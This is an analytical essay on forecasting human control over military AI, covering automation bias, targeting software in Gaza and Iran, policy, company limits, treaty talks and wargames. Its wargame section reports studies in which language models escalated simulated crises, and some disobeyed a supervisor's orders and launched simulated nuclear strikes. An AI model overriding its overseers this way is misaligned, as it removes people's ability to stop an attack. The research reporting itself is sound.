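*Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, describes two recommendations from the Army laboratory's team. The team recommended redesigning the automation around effective control by the operator, after what it called "undisciplined automation" of Patriot's functions, and reconsidering how much expertise a crew needs. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. This may be the most useful finding for forecasters, because it means that an army can know about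 a weakness in human control and still go to war without fixing it.

The 18% figure is much less useful because it comes from only eleven engagements, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%, and because the next war will involve different aircraft, software and crews.

### Did air defence make nominal control normal?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) see such accidents as part of a longer history. They catalogued automated functions in 28 air-defence systems and studied well-known failures, including Iran's downing of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. According to Bode's (2021) summary, they concluded that decades of building and using these systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations and set a bad precedent for what counts as control.

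Automation can plausibly weaken human oversight gradually. As each new function takes over a task that a person used to do, the person's job shrinks toward watching a screen and confirming. Someone who no longer does the task loses the practice needed to notice when the computer gets it wrong. Meanwhile, the government can truthfully report that a human is in the loop, and other governments can cite the same arrangement to defend their own weapons. *Meaning-less human control* (Drone Wars UK, 2021) quotes an estimate that about 89 countries operate air-defence systems, so many governments could follow the precedent.

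Famous failures can show that human control sometimes exists in name only, but not how often, because a crew that overrules its computer and spares an airliner rarely makes the news. Air defence is also an extreme case, since an incoming missile may leave no time for a proper check. The argument is therefore stronger as a warning about what governments will accept as human control than as a measure of how much control crews have lost.

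### Target recommendations in Gaza

Programs that recommend targets on the ground usually leave people more time to check them. Most public information about their use in Gaza comes from unnamed sources. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, a program that scores people as suspected militants, for the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call. One source, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), said staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, enough to check that the target was a man.

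The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. It said Lavender was a database (Fortune, 2024) and that analysts must examine each target independently (The Conversation, *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*).

A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and accounts from more than a dozen people. It reported that vetting a recommended target took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, the rules required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction. Two people told the Post that the IDF cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration, and another source said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male. The IDF replied that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and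 that the tools had "minimised collateral damage".

Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's report to argue that the 20-second claim was probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required. The Post's range contradicts 20 seconds as a general rule. But the same report describes attacks with no corroboration, and the two figures may refer to different steps, such as vetting a name and giving final approval for a strike.

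The Post's figures also suggest that a shortage of staff wasn't the main reason for quick checks. It reported about 300 soldiers working around the clock in the target centre. The IDF announced on 2 November 2023, 26 days after the Hamas attack, that Gospel had helped it hit 12,000 targets:

targets per day: 12,000 ÷ 26 ≈ 460

staff time per target: 300 soldiers × 8 hours ÷ 460 ≈ 5 hours

This is an upper limit, because the soldiers had other work and Lavender also produced names. But even a tenth of that time would be half an hour, so where checks took seconds, commanders had probably decided that was long enough.

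If so, some control had moved up the hierarchy. Senior officers decided how much corroboration a target needed and how many civilian deaths to accept, and the person reviewing a name had little left to decide. But according to the Post, the reports senior officers received didn't show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, so they couldn't apply more caution to one than to the other.

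People can check every target properly and still lose some control over how many are attacked. The former chief of staff, Aviv Kohavi, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the software produced 100 a day. Shereshevsky argues that armies used to leave many lawful targets alone partly because they couldn't find or attack them all, and that software removes this limit. He presents this as theory rather than an experimental result, but a forecast of human control should include it because limiting the use of force is part of that control.

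### The war against Iran

Targeting software has spread well beyond Israel. Ukraine uses Delta and similar programs to combine sensor data and recommend actions. In the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly relied on the Maven Smart System, which helps staff find targets and passes them to commanders. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, write that steps that once took hours or days took minutes, and that the software helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

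In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave the official reply to worries about control. He wrote that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, and that AI can turn processes of hours or days into seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Both statements can be true, but they don't establish how long a person looks at each target.

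Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also report that an Army corps using Maven did with 20 people the work that took 2,000 in 2003. If the output is the same, staff time per target has fallen by 99%. Much of the time saved had probably been spent on routine work such as copying coordinates and chasing reports, but some of it may have given staff a chance to notice mistakes.

### When automation makes fewer mistakes

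People make deadly mistakes even without automation bias. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use this as an example of algorithm aversion, because the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew, under extreme stress, believed otherwise. The Australian trainees who shot the person with the camera made a similar error.

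Weaker human control can therefore go together with fewer wrongful strikes. Suppose one program is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewers catch 60% of the errors, while a better program is wrong 1% of the time and its reviewers, lulled by its record, catch only 10%:

First program: 10% × 0.4 = 4% of proposals are wrong and get through

Better program: 1% × 0.9 = 0.9%

The reviewers of the better program exercise much less control, but civilians are still safer under it if the number of proposed strikes stays the same. If the better program also leads the army to make ten times as many strikes, however, there will be about nine wrongful strikes for every four before. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* makes a similar distinction. AI advice may save lives where the AI outperforms people, but overtrust may lead to more deaths where people would have done better alone.

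Training and design can also improve how well people check a system's output. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which making people verify the output themselves reduced automation bias the most, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. The Patriot inquiries made similar recommendations, calling for crews with more expertise and automation that leaves the operator in charge. A forecaster who assumes that oversight can only get worse would have to explain why armies won't adopt these remedies. The Defense Science Board's puzzlement over Patriot suggests one reason, that armies can leave a known problem alone for years.

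### Putting the evidence into a forecast

The experiments suggest to a forecaster that people rely on a machine more when the task is hard, when they are bad at it and when they believe that someone has tested the machine. In the nine-country survey, these effects were mostly a few percentage points. The gap between cadets and the public in following wrong advice was about ten points. But the reports from Gaza suggest that the rules a reviewer works under can matter far more than any of these factors.

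Suppose a program proposes 1,000 men as targets and 50 of them are civilians. If reviewers accept mistakes as often as the cadets did, they will approve 4 of the 50 civilians as targets. At the public's rate, they will approve 9. If they check only that the target is male, they will approve all 50. A forecaster would learn more from an army's rules on corroboration than from another survey of its cadets' attitudes to AI.

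Even the 4 and the 9 are illustrations rather than estimates for a real war. Nobody in these experiments had worked night shifts for weeks, lost friends to the enemy or had a commander demanding more targets. The aircraft task also measured only how people respond to advice, so it couldn't measure failures in which the software doesn't warn about a school and nobody checks for one.

The aircraft task probably also makes human judgment look better than it would be in practice, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's. An analyst who opens a list of suspects sees the machine's answer first.

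## Predicting whether armed forces will field autonomy and which rules will hold

How well people check a machine's proposals matters only while an army requires them to. An army can stop using human checks by buying weapons that act without human approval, or by dropping the rule that requires approval. A forecast of whether armies will field autonomy therefore has to estimate both how much pressure they face to use it and how long the rules against it will last.

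What a weapon can do is a poor guide to whether armed forces will field autonomy or which rules will hold. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition, drones that circle until they find a target, in 16 countries. It also notes that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat. Some armies leave such modes switched off, so forecasters have to work out what would make an army turn them on. Tan writes that Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still made the final decision to attack.

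### What pushes armies to delegate

Jamming is probably the strongest pressure on armed forces to field autonomy, because it cuts the link between a weapon and its pilot. Tan cites Ukrainian intelligence as saying that the V2U, a Russian loitering munition deployed in February 2025, can find, choose and attack targets without that link.

But armies can keep human control despite jamming. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them. Jamming can't affect the cable, so the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until the last moment. The cable adds weight, snags on trees and limits the range. Forecasters can't tell which remedy an army will choose just from knowing that jamming is heavy. Knowing what share of targets is beyond the reach of a cable would help more.

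Armies also run short of drone crews, because pilots take time to train and the enemy hunts them. Software that flies the drone eases a shortage of skill by letting beginners attack targets they have picked themselves. It eases a shortage of people only if each person runs more drones, which leaves less time for each decision.

Speed adds pressure mainly in defence against fast weapons, as the calculations of decision time showed.

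Commanders also have reasons to be cautious about autonomous weapons. Tan lists hacking, unintended attacks and unexpected conditions in the environment as weaknesses, and an officer whose own troops are near the target will take these more seriously than someone selling the weapons.

### A race between two armies

Many forecasts of fielding assume a race in which each side delegates because it expects the other to. A small game shows what such a race requires. Armies A and B each decide whether to keep a person confirming every strike or delegate that decision to a machine. Delegating lowers an army's payoff by c = 2, to account for the friendly troops and civilians hit by mistake and the allies lost as a result. An army that delegates alone gains g = 1 from acting faster. An army that keeps confirmation while the other delegates loses l = 3. The units are arbitrary, and A's payoff comes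 first in each cell.

| | B keeps confirmation | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps confirmation | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| A delegates | −1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B keeps confirmation, A does better by keeping it too (0 against −1). If B delegates, A does better by delegating (−2 against −3). Both armies can therefore settle on restraint or on delegation, although both prefer restraint. A's choice depends on p, the probability it gives to B delegating:

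A delegates if g(1 − p) + lp > c, or p > (c − g) ÷ (l − g) = (2 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 50%

The race disappears or becomes unavoidable with other numbers. If delegating alone gains 2.5 instead of 1, each army delegates regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up at −2. If mistakes lower an army's payoff by 4 instead of 2, neither army delegates, even if it expects the other to. The result depends on how three quantities rank in size, and nobody has measured any of them.

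The game also shows one way AI progress could lead armies to field autonomy. If better software lowers the loss from mistakes from 2 to 1.5, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%, and two armies could start to delegate even though they trust each other as much as before. A published forecast that the rival will delegate could also lead an army to delegate, by raising p.

An agreement with inspections has the opposite effect. If an army that delegates alone expects a penalty of 1, its gain drops to zero and the threshold rises to 67%. But the expected penalty is the size of the penalty times the chance of getting caught, and inspectors would struggle to detect a change of software, so the penalty might have to be very large.

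The model leaves out a good deal. Armies delegate one weapon at a time, and c includes civilian deaths only to the extent that the government cares about them or faces consequences for them. The table also assumes that the war happens either way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry most that leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers will go to war more readily, a concern some of the Hamburg experts also raised. If they are right, this danger grows as the weapons improve, even if civilian casualties fall.

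The race model is also hard to test. Russia and Ukraine have both moved toward autonomy, as the model predicts, but heavy jamming would have led each to do so even if the other had not. Better evidence would be an army with unjammed radio links that adopts autonomy after its rival does.

### Money and organisation

Even when incentives are strong, a forecaster still has to estimate how quickly an army will act on them. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who also co-authored the nine-country aircraft experiment, proposed adoption-capacity theory. It uses an innovation's financial cost and the organisational change it requires to predict how it will spread. Aircraft carriers are expensive and force a navy to reorganise around them, so few countries have a real carrier fleet. Cheap innovations spread fast if they fit existing units, but if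 they upset careers and habits, young organisations adopt them first and old, successful ones adopt them late.

Autonomous drones seem to belong in that last group. Even a large one isn't very expensive by military standards. Simmons-Edler and colleagues put the Valkyrie, a jet drone that accompanies crewed fighters, at $2–5 million, less than some missiles. The harder part is deciding who commands the drones, who repairs them and whether running them leads to promotion. On this theory, a new career path is a better sign than a new prototype that a force will field them.

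By that standard the United States moved quickly in 2026. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to reach initial operational capability. The services were to receive directions on robotics careers by 4 December, and the president was to receive a nominee for commander by 7 January.

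Congress has to authorise a new combatant command. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation, so a refusal would probably lead to a weaker command rather than none. The mission statement that Vincent quotes covers scale, cost and speed of adaptation, but not human control.

### Targets the Pentagon missed

Official targets have a bad record as forecasts of fielding, even though they come with a number and a date. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. In 2010 all American bombers still had crews, because the Pentagon had dropped its main programme for an unmanned strike jet in 2006. The Army's Future Combat Systems programme was supposed to supply many of the ground vehicles, but the Pentagon cancelled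 it in 2009. In 2015 most of the Army's ground robots were for tasks such as bomb disposal.

Congress was right that the military would move toward unmanned aircraft. By a Congressional Research Service count from early 2012, nearly a third of all American military aircraft were unmanned. Most were Ravens, small unarmed drones that soldiers launch by hand, and none were deep-strike aircraft. A forecast that a third of aircraft would be unmanned, without specifying the kind, would have come true only slightly late.

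The goal was also limited evidence about human control. The act referred to "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so the armed forces could have met the goal in full with a person remotely piloting every aircraft.

The Replicator programme had a shorter deadline. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues took the programme as a sign of a drastic shift within a few years. By August 2025 the military had received hundreds, according to press reports, which attributed the shortfall to unreliable drones, slow production and trouble with the software for coordinating different makers' products. The military had strong incentives and the money, but its organisation wasn't ready, roughly as adoption-capacity theory would predict.

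A forecaster could turn this record into a starting probability with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones:

(successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2) = (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 20%

The 20% is only a starting point. The true rate is likely to be higher, since people remember these three targets partly because they failed. The October 2027 target is also much easier to meet than a count of working drones, because the Pentagon itself decides when a command has reached initial operational capability. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that China and Russia have given 2028–2030 as targets for starting major automation of their forces, which is easier still because it only requires them to start.

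Current American plans are far larger than Replicator. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54.6 billion for Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, roughly 240 times the group's budget the year before. If Congress grants the money, large purchases become much more likely, but factories and training schools will have to grow at a rate that Replicator could not achieve.

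### Reported killings without a human decision

The first lethal uses of autonomy are another leading indicator because, unlike budgets, they show that some commander has accepted the risk at least once. But most public claims of such uses have only one source, which often has a stake in the claim.

The best-known case became public in 2026. According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, via New Scientist and Ars Technica. He said that AI identified the targets in an area people had selected: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

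The evidence is a named insider's public statement, which is better than a rumour. But a drone maker benefits from a reputation for lethal products, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites no independent check of the deaths or the software's logs. If the account is right, the swarm fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon, since people chose the area and software chose the targets. The attack still wouldn't settle a forecasting question about fielding that excludes trials, because Ars Technica called it a one-time test in its headline.

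There is more physical evidence for a strike in the Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026, which the New York Times reported in August. A Russian drone killed three civilians. Forensic analysis found that it had flown without a link to an operator and steered itself with a commercial Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

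Nobody could have called back the drone that killed three people, but it is less clear that a machine decided to kill them. The software was apparently aiming for a fuel tank and flew badly. Castellanos-Jankiewicz holds that the operators had selected only a category of target. But if they had selected the tanks at that particular station, the drone might be semi-autonomous under the American rules. Investigators can tell from the wreck that the radio was silent and which chip was on board, but perhaps not how narrowly the operators had defined the target before launch.

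Older and vaguer claims deserve less weight. The claim that a Kargu-2 drone hunted people in Libya originated in a 2021 UN report, which didn't confirm that the drone killed anyone. The manufacturer disputes that the weapon acted autonomously. The claims about the V2U originated with Ukrainian intelligence, which had access to captured drones but serves a party to the war.

The United States is the most confusing case. In July 2026 Tan knew of no reports that American forces had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons. In November *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), an AFP report in Gulf News, said that analysts had noted their use in American attacks on Iran, but it named no weapon or strike. Either new information had come out since July or the analysts were using a looser definition. The claim shouldn't change a forecast much until someone names an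 incident.

How far should a case like Bakhmut move it? Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an army will use such swarms routinely within three years, and thinks a lethal test three times as likely from an army on that path as from one that isn't:

0.3 × 3 ÷ (0.3 × 3 + 0.7) ≈ 56%

That answer assumes the test certainly happened. A forecaster who is only 60% sure that it did should end up nearer 45%. The forecast also covers only whether forces field swarms, not how much control commanders keep. Routine use of swarms over trenches that hold only soldiers would leave commanders with more control over who dies than routine use in a town.

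### Will the American directive hold?

Rules can slow fielding or determine what form it takes, but they change, so a forecaster has to predict them as well. Directive 3000.09 is easier to change than most because it is the Pentagon's own policy, which it can rewrite without asking Congress. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in early June 2026 President Trump told the armed forces and security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI. The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

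The 90 days ended in early September. In mid-November Gulf News still gave "appropriate levels of human judgement" as the American standard, so the phrase, at least, seems to have lasted. It will probably last the next few years too, since it survived the 2023 revision and a Senate committee now wants to put it into law.

A rule can come to cover fewer weapons even if its wording stays the same. Tan gives the example of a swarm launched against a particular formation of tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one, and whether they are still the "specific target group" that the commander selected. If the Pentagon answers yes to both, the swarm remains semi-autonomous and avoids senior review under the same definition. A forecaster should therefore ask about such rulings,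 or about how many weapons go through the review and how many fail it.

The Senate text would give forecasters more information. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence bill that the Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection and keep records of failures and near misses. The bill would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from nuclear targeting.

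Those records could supply the missing figures on how often operators reject mistaken proposals, although the public might never see them. The text is still a committee draft, but it is more likely to survive than most proposals of its kind because it largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats and the Republican majority accepted it.

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would also leave the testing of autonomous weapons to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two thirds. An army that buys many more autonomous weapons and has far fewer people to test them could comply fully with the bill and still know little about how its weapons behave. The testing office's budget may therefore be more useful than the bill's text for forecasting human control.

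### What AI companies refuse to do

Companies can also set rules by refusing to sell. Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, ruled out their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security. Anthropic went to court.

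OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. The terms it published bar the military from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed that policy, the contract's limit might well loosen too, so a forecaster shouldn't count the policy and the contract as separate safeguards.

Anthropic's limit could also expire, for a different reason. Gulf News quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that today's best models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". In the race model, this is a claim about the harm mistakes would cause, and it gets weaker as AI models improve. A company that objected on principle to machines killing people would be easier to predict, because its objection wouldn't depend on how reliable the models were.

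The longer record suggests that company limits loosen. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Even if most companies held firm, the military needs only one willing supplier. Suppose there are five suitable companies and each has an even chance of agreeing:

P(at least one agrees) = 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

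Each company watches what happens to the others, so their choices aren't independent, but all five would be likely to refuse only if those choices were very closely linked. An army can also use a model that anyone can download, without needing a supplier's agreement.

The dispute affects small drones less than the headlines implied, because they can't carry models that large. Company limits matter more for headquarters programs that sort intelligence, propose targets or plan missions, and for the engineers who write a drone's code. Most of these programs only make recommendations, so a supplier could forbid the use of its models in autonomous weapons and still sell software like Lavender.

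### The Geneva talks

A treaty would apply more widely than a directive or a contract. The countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 members, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) described several countries' positions beforehand, and the legal news site JURIST reported the result.

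| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| United States | Five more years of talks, toward a non-binding agreement |
| Russia | No negotiations; it considers existing law sufficient |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A legally binding protocol |
| The Swiss chair | Two years to negotiate a binding protocol |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiations that leave open whether the result would bind |
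| Campaigners such as Stop Killer Robots | Binding rules soon, with a ban on weapons that target people |

Most governments sided with the treaty bloc. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, and The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) put the number at around 100. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal.

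Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafts through the last night of negotiations. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but the changes in wording are informative whether or not one shares that goal. On Friday afternoon the text proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". Later drafts changed this to a protocol, and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 they were gone. Delegates agreed that the expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

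The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and again called for binding rules (ICRC 2026), while the Swiss chair spoke of a "significant step forward". The previous mandate partly supports the chair's view. Under it, the experts could "consider and formulate" only "a set of elements of an instrument", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA 2025). They agreed on such a set in 2026, as a United Nations transcript records, and can now draft the instrument itself. In Løvold's view, the United States and Russia keep a veto over every later step. The chair's and Løvold's descriptions are both accurate, but the veto matters more for a forecast.

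With a veto, the number of supporters tells a forecaster very little. The forecast should concentrate on the states most likely to refuse. Suppose the United States, Russia and Israel, which all opposed binding rules, each had a 30% chance of accepting a binding protocol in 2028:

If they decide independently: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 3%

If they always decide alike: 30%

The true figure is between the two, probably nearer the lower one, because Russia refused even the word "negotiate". Adding 20 supporters to the 98 would not change either figure.

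A binding protocol would affect human control unevenly. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN and the Red Cross want to ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, and weapons that target people. The Bakhmut swarm, as its maker described it, would violate the ban on targeting people. The Zaporizhzhia drone was aimed at fuel tanks, so only the ban on unpredictable weapons would apply, and its operators could argue that they had predicted the effect and the drone had malfunctioned. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) interprets unpredictability broadly, because users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. Governments that own such weapons are unlikely to accept such a broad interpretation.

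Neither ban would cover programs that only recommend targets. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda was "very narrow" for this reason, and pointed to the war against Iran, in which American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day. Even if a treaty were certain, forecasters would have little reason to expect more careful checks of the targets that programs recommend.

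If the talks end in a non-binding text, forecasts of whether armed forces will field autonomous weapons should hardly change, because the countries that build most of these weapons wanted that outcome and don't expect it to stop them. Shared definitions in the text would at least make later forecasts easier to score.

The third possibility is that the treaty bloc writes its own treaty outside the CCW, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Forecasters would then need separate forecasts of human control for members and non-members, and would have to allow for members leaving. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, announced that they were leaving the mine treaty. They had kept to it for years but decided to leave as the threat from Russia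 grew, and the case for autonomous weapons would also look strongest to them under such a threat.

Timing favours the armies in any case. The experts have until the end of 2028 to finish a text, and governments would then need years to ratify a protocol. If the Autonomous Warfare Command opens on schedule in October 2027, its officers will be writing instructions for drone crews more than a year before the experts' deadline.

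## Wargames and simulated crises

An army may abandon its peacetime instructions on autonomous weapons in the first hours of a crisis. Researchers can rarely watch commanders make decisions in a real confrontation, so they run wargames, in which they assign people roles in an invented confrontation and record what those people do.

A wargame's designers write a scenario and usually set up a Blue team for their own side and a Red team for the enemy. Each team gets a list of forces, some intelligence about its opponent and perhaps orders from a president. Each turn, the teams decide what to do, and an umpire, known as Control, works out the results from rules, dice or judgment. Lecture slides from ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament, trace wargaming at the US Naval War College back to 1886. They also cite Admiral Nimitz's statement that its games had predicted every Japanese tactic except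 kamikaze attacks. A forecaster would also want to know how many tactics the games predicted that Japan never used.

Some of a wargame's results reflect choices its designers made. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. They had to alter the rules and combat statistics themselves, so the game could help them explore tactics but couldn't establish how well such vehicles would really shoot.

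A wargame produces a set of decisions that particular people made under stated conditions. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) add that games are also valuable for showing how and why players reach their decisions, which is why the discussion after the game matters. Suppose six of ten teams let their drones fire without approval once the enemy starts jamming. That 60% describes those players in that scenario, not the chance that a real army would do the same, because the game doesn't show how often real crises resemble the scenario or how closely real commanders resemble the players.

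Comparisons within a game are more reliable. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that researchers ran in 2023 as a randomised trial, with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The researchers varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI, so they could attribute differences in play to that knowledge.

Most wargames about military AI explore how a crisis unfolds after people have handed decisions to machines. Very few test whether people would hand them over, which forecasters need to know first to predict how much control humans will keep.

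### RAND's game with adjustable autonomy

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and eight co-authors, draws on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems in which players could choose how autonomously their systems operated. The speed of the systems led to unintended escalation.

The game also suggested that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than unmanned ones, although switching to unmanned systems would not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally. Wong and colleagues concluded that the mix of humans and machines on each side could change how a conflict escalates. Suppose one navy patrols with crewed ships and the other with drones. The first navy might sink a drone as a mild warning, since nobody dies. If the remaining drones automatically return fire and kill sailors, the warning could start a war. Wong and colleagues also expect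 machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

Players used the autonomy settings to signal resolve, which is the most interesting result for forecasts of human control. In the race model of two armies, by contrast, each army delegated only to fight faster or to avoid falling behind. According to Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when backed by an automated system, because people have less control over it. An army that confirms every strike in peacetime might therefore stop doing so in a crisis to show its rival that it is resolved.

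But a single exploratory game can't show how common any of this would be. The escalation would have looked the same whether it happens in nearly all such crises or only one in five. The authors recommended playing more scenarios.

### Language models as governments

Language models made it easy to play the same crisis many times. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models from 2023 in games with eight invented countries. In each game, copies of a single model ran all eight countries for 14 turns without human supervision. Each turn, every copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and GPT-3.5 described the consequences. There were three starting scenarios: no initial conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack. Each model played each scenario ten times, for a total of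 150 games.

To measure escalation, the team sorted actions into six levels of severity and gave each level a score:

score = 2ˣ − 4, for x = 1 to 6

This gives −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary business, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear escalation. One nuclear attack therefore cancels out 30 peaceful gestures. A country's score for a turn is the sum over its actions. These are the results for the scenario with no initial conflict:

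| Model | Average escalation score | Violent non-nuclear actions per game | Nuclear actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

GPT-4-Base had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, so its behavior is a poor guide to that of the products people used. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly during the games. In some games, escalation rose by more than half in a single turn, with no pattern that researchers could have used to predict it.

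The averages in the table are misleading, though. Llama-2-Chat had the lowest score but sometimes used nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 scored more than twice as high but took no violent actions. The percentages in the paper imply that GPT-4 took roughly 760 actions per game and Llama-2-Chat about 250, so GPT-4's many threatening gestures outweighed Llama-2-Chat's few attacks. Someone choosing a model by its average score could have picked the more dangerous one. The count of nuclear actions is a better measure of the risk that matters most, but such actions are rare, so estimating it takes many more games.

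These models are long out of date. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 paper, summarises a 2025 study that found similar results in twelve later models, including GPT-4o and o1. Some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. This bears more directly on human control than any escalation score, because control includes the ability to stop an attack.

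### Would people delegate?

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing whether people would hand over the decision. The researchers recruited 107 national security experts and divided them into 21 teams. In the scenario, the teams advised the American president as Chinese militia boats surrounded a US carrier group near Taiwan. Each team recommended a response and set the rules for a new AI weapon. The options included letting it fire automatically, using it only for targeting, and not using it. The researchers randomly varied what they told teams about the weapon's accuracy (high or low) and its crew's training (good or poor).

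Neither fact had a statistically significant effect on the human teams, though accuracy may have had some effect. With 21 teams, only a very large effect would have been significant. For example, the difference would not have been significant even if three of ten teams had delegated with the less accurate weapon and seven of eleven with the more accurate one.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate teams with the same kinds of background, in sets of 80 games. GPT-3.5 matched the human players' frequency on 13 of the 21 available actions, and GPT-4 matched it on 8. But compared with the experts, GPT-3.5 favoured automatic fire more, and GPT-4 favoured automated targeting more. A forecaster who had used either model in place of officers would have overestimated how readily officers delegate to machines.

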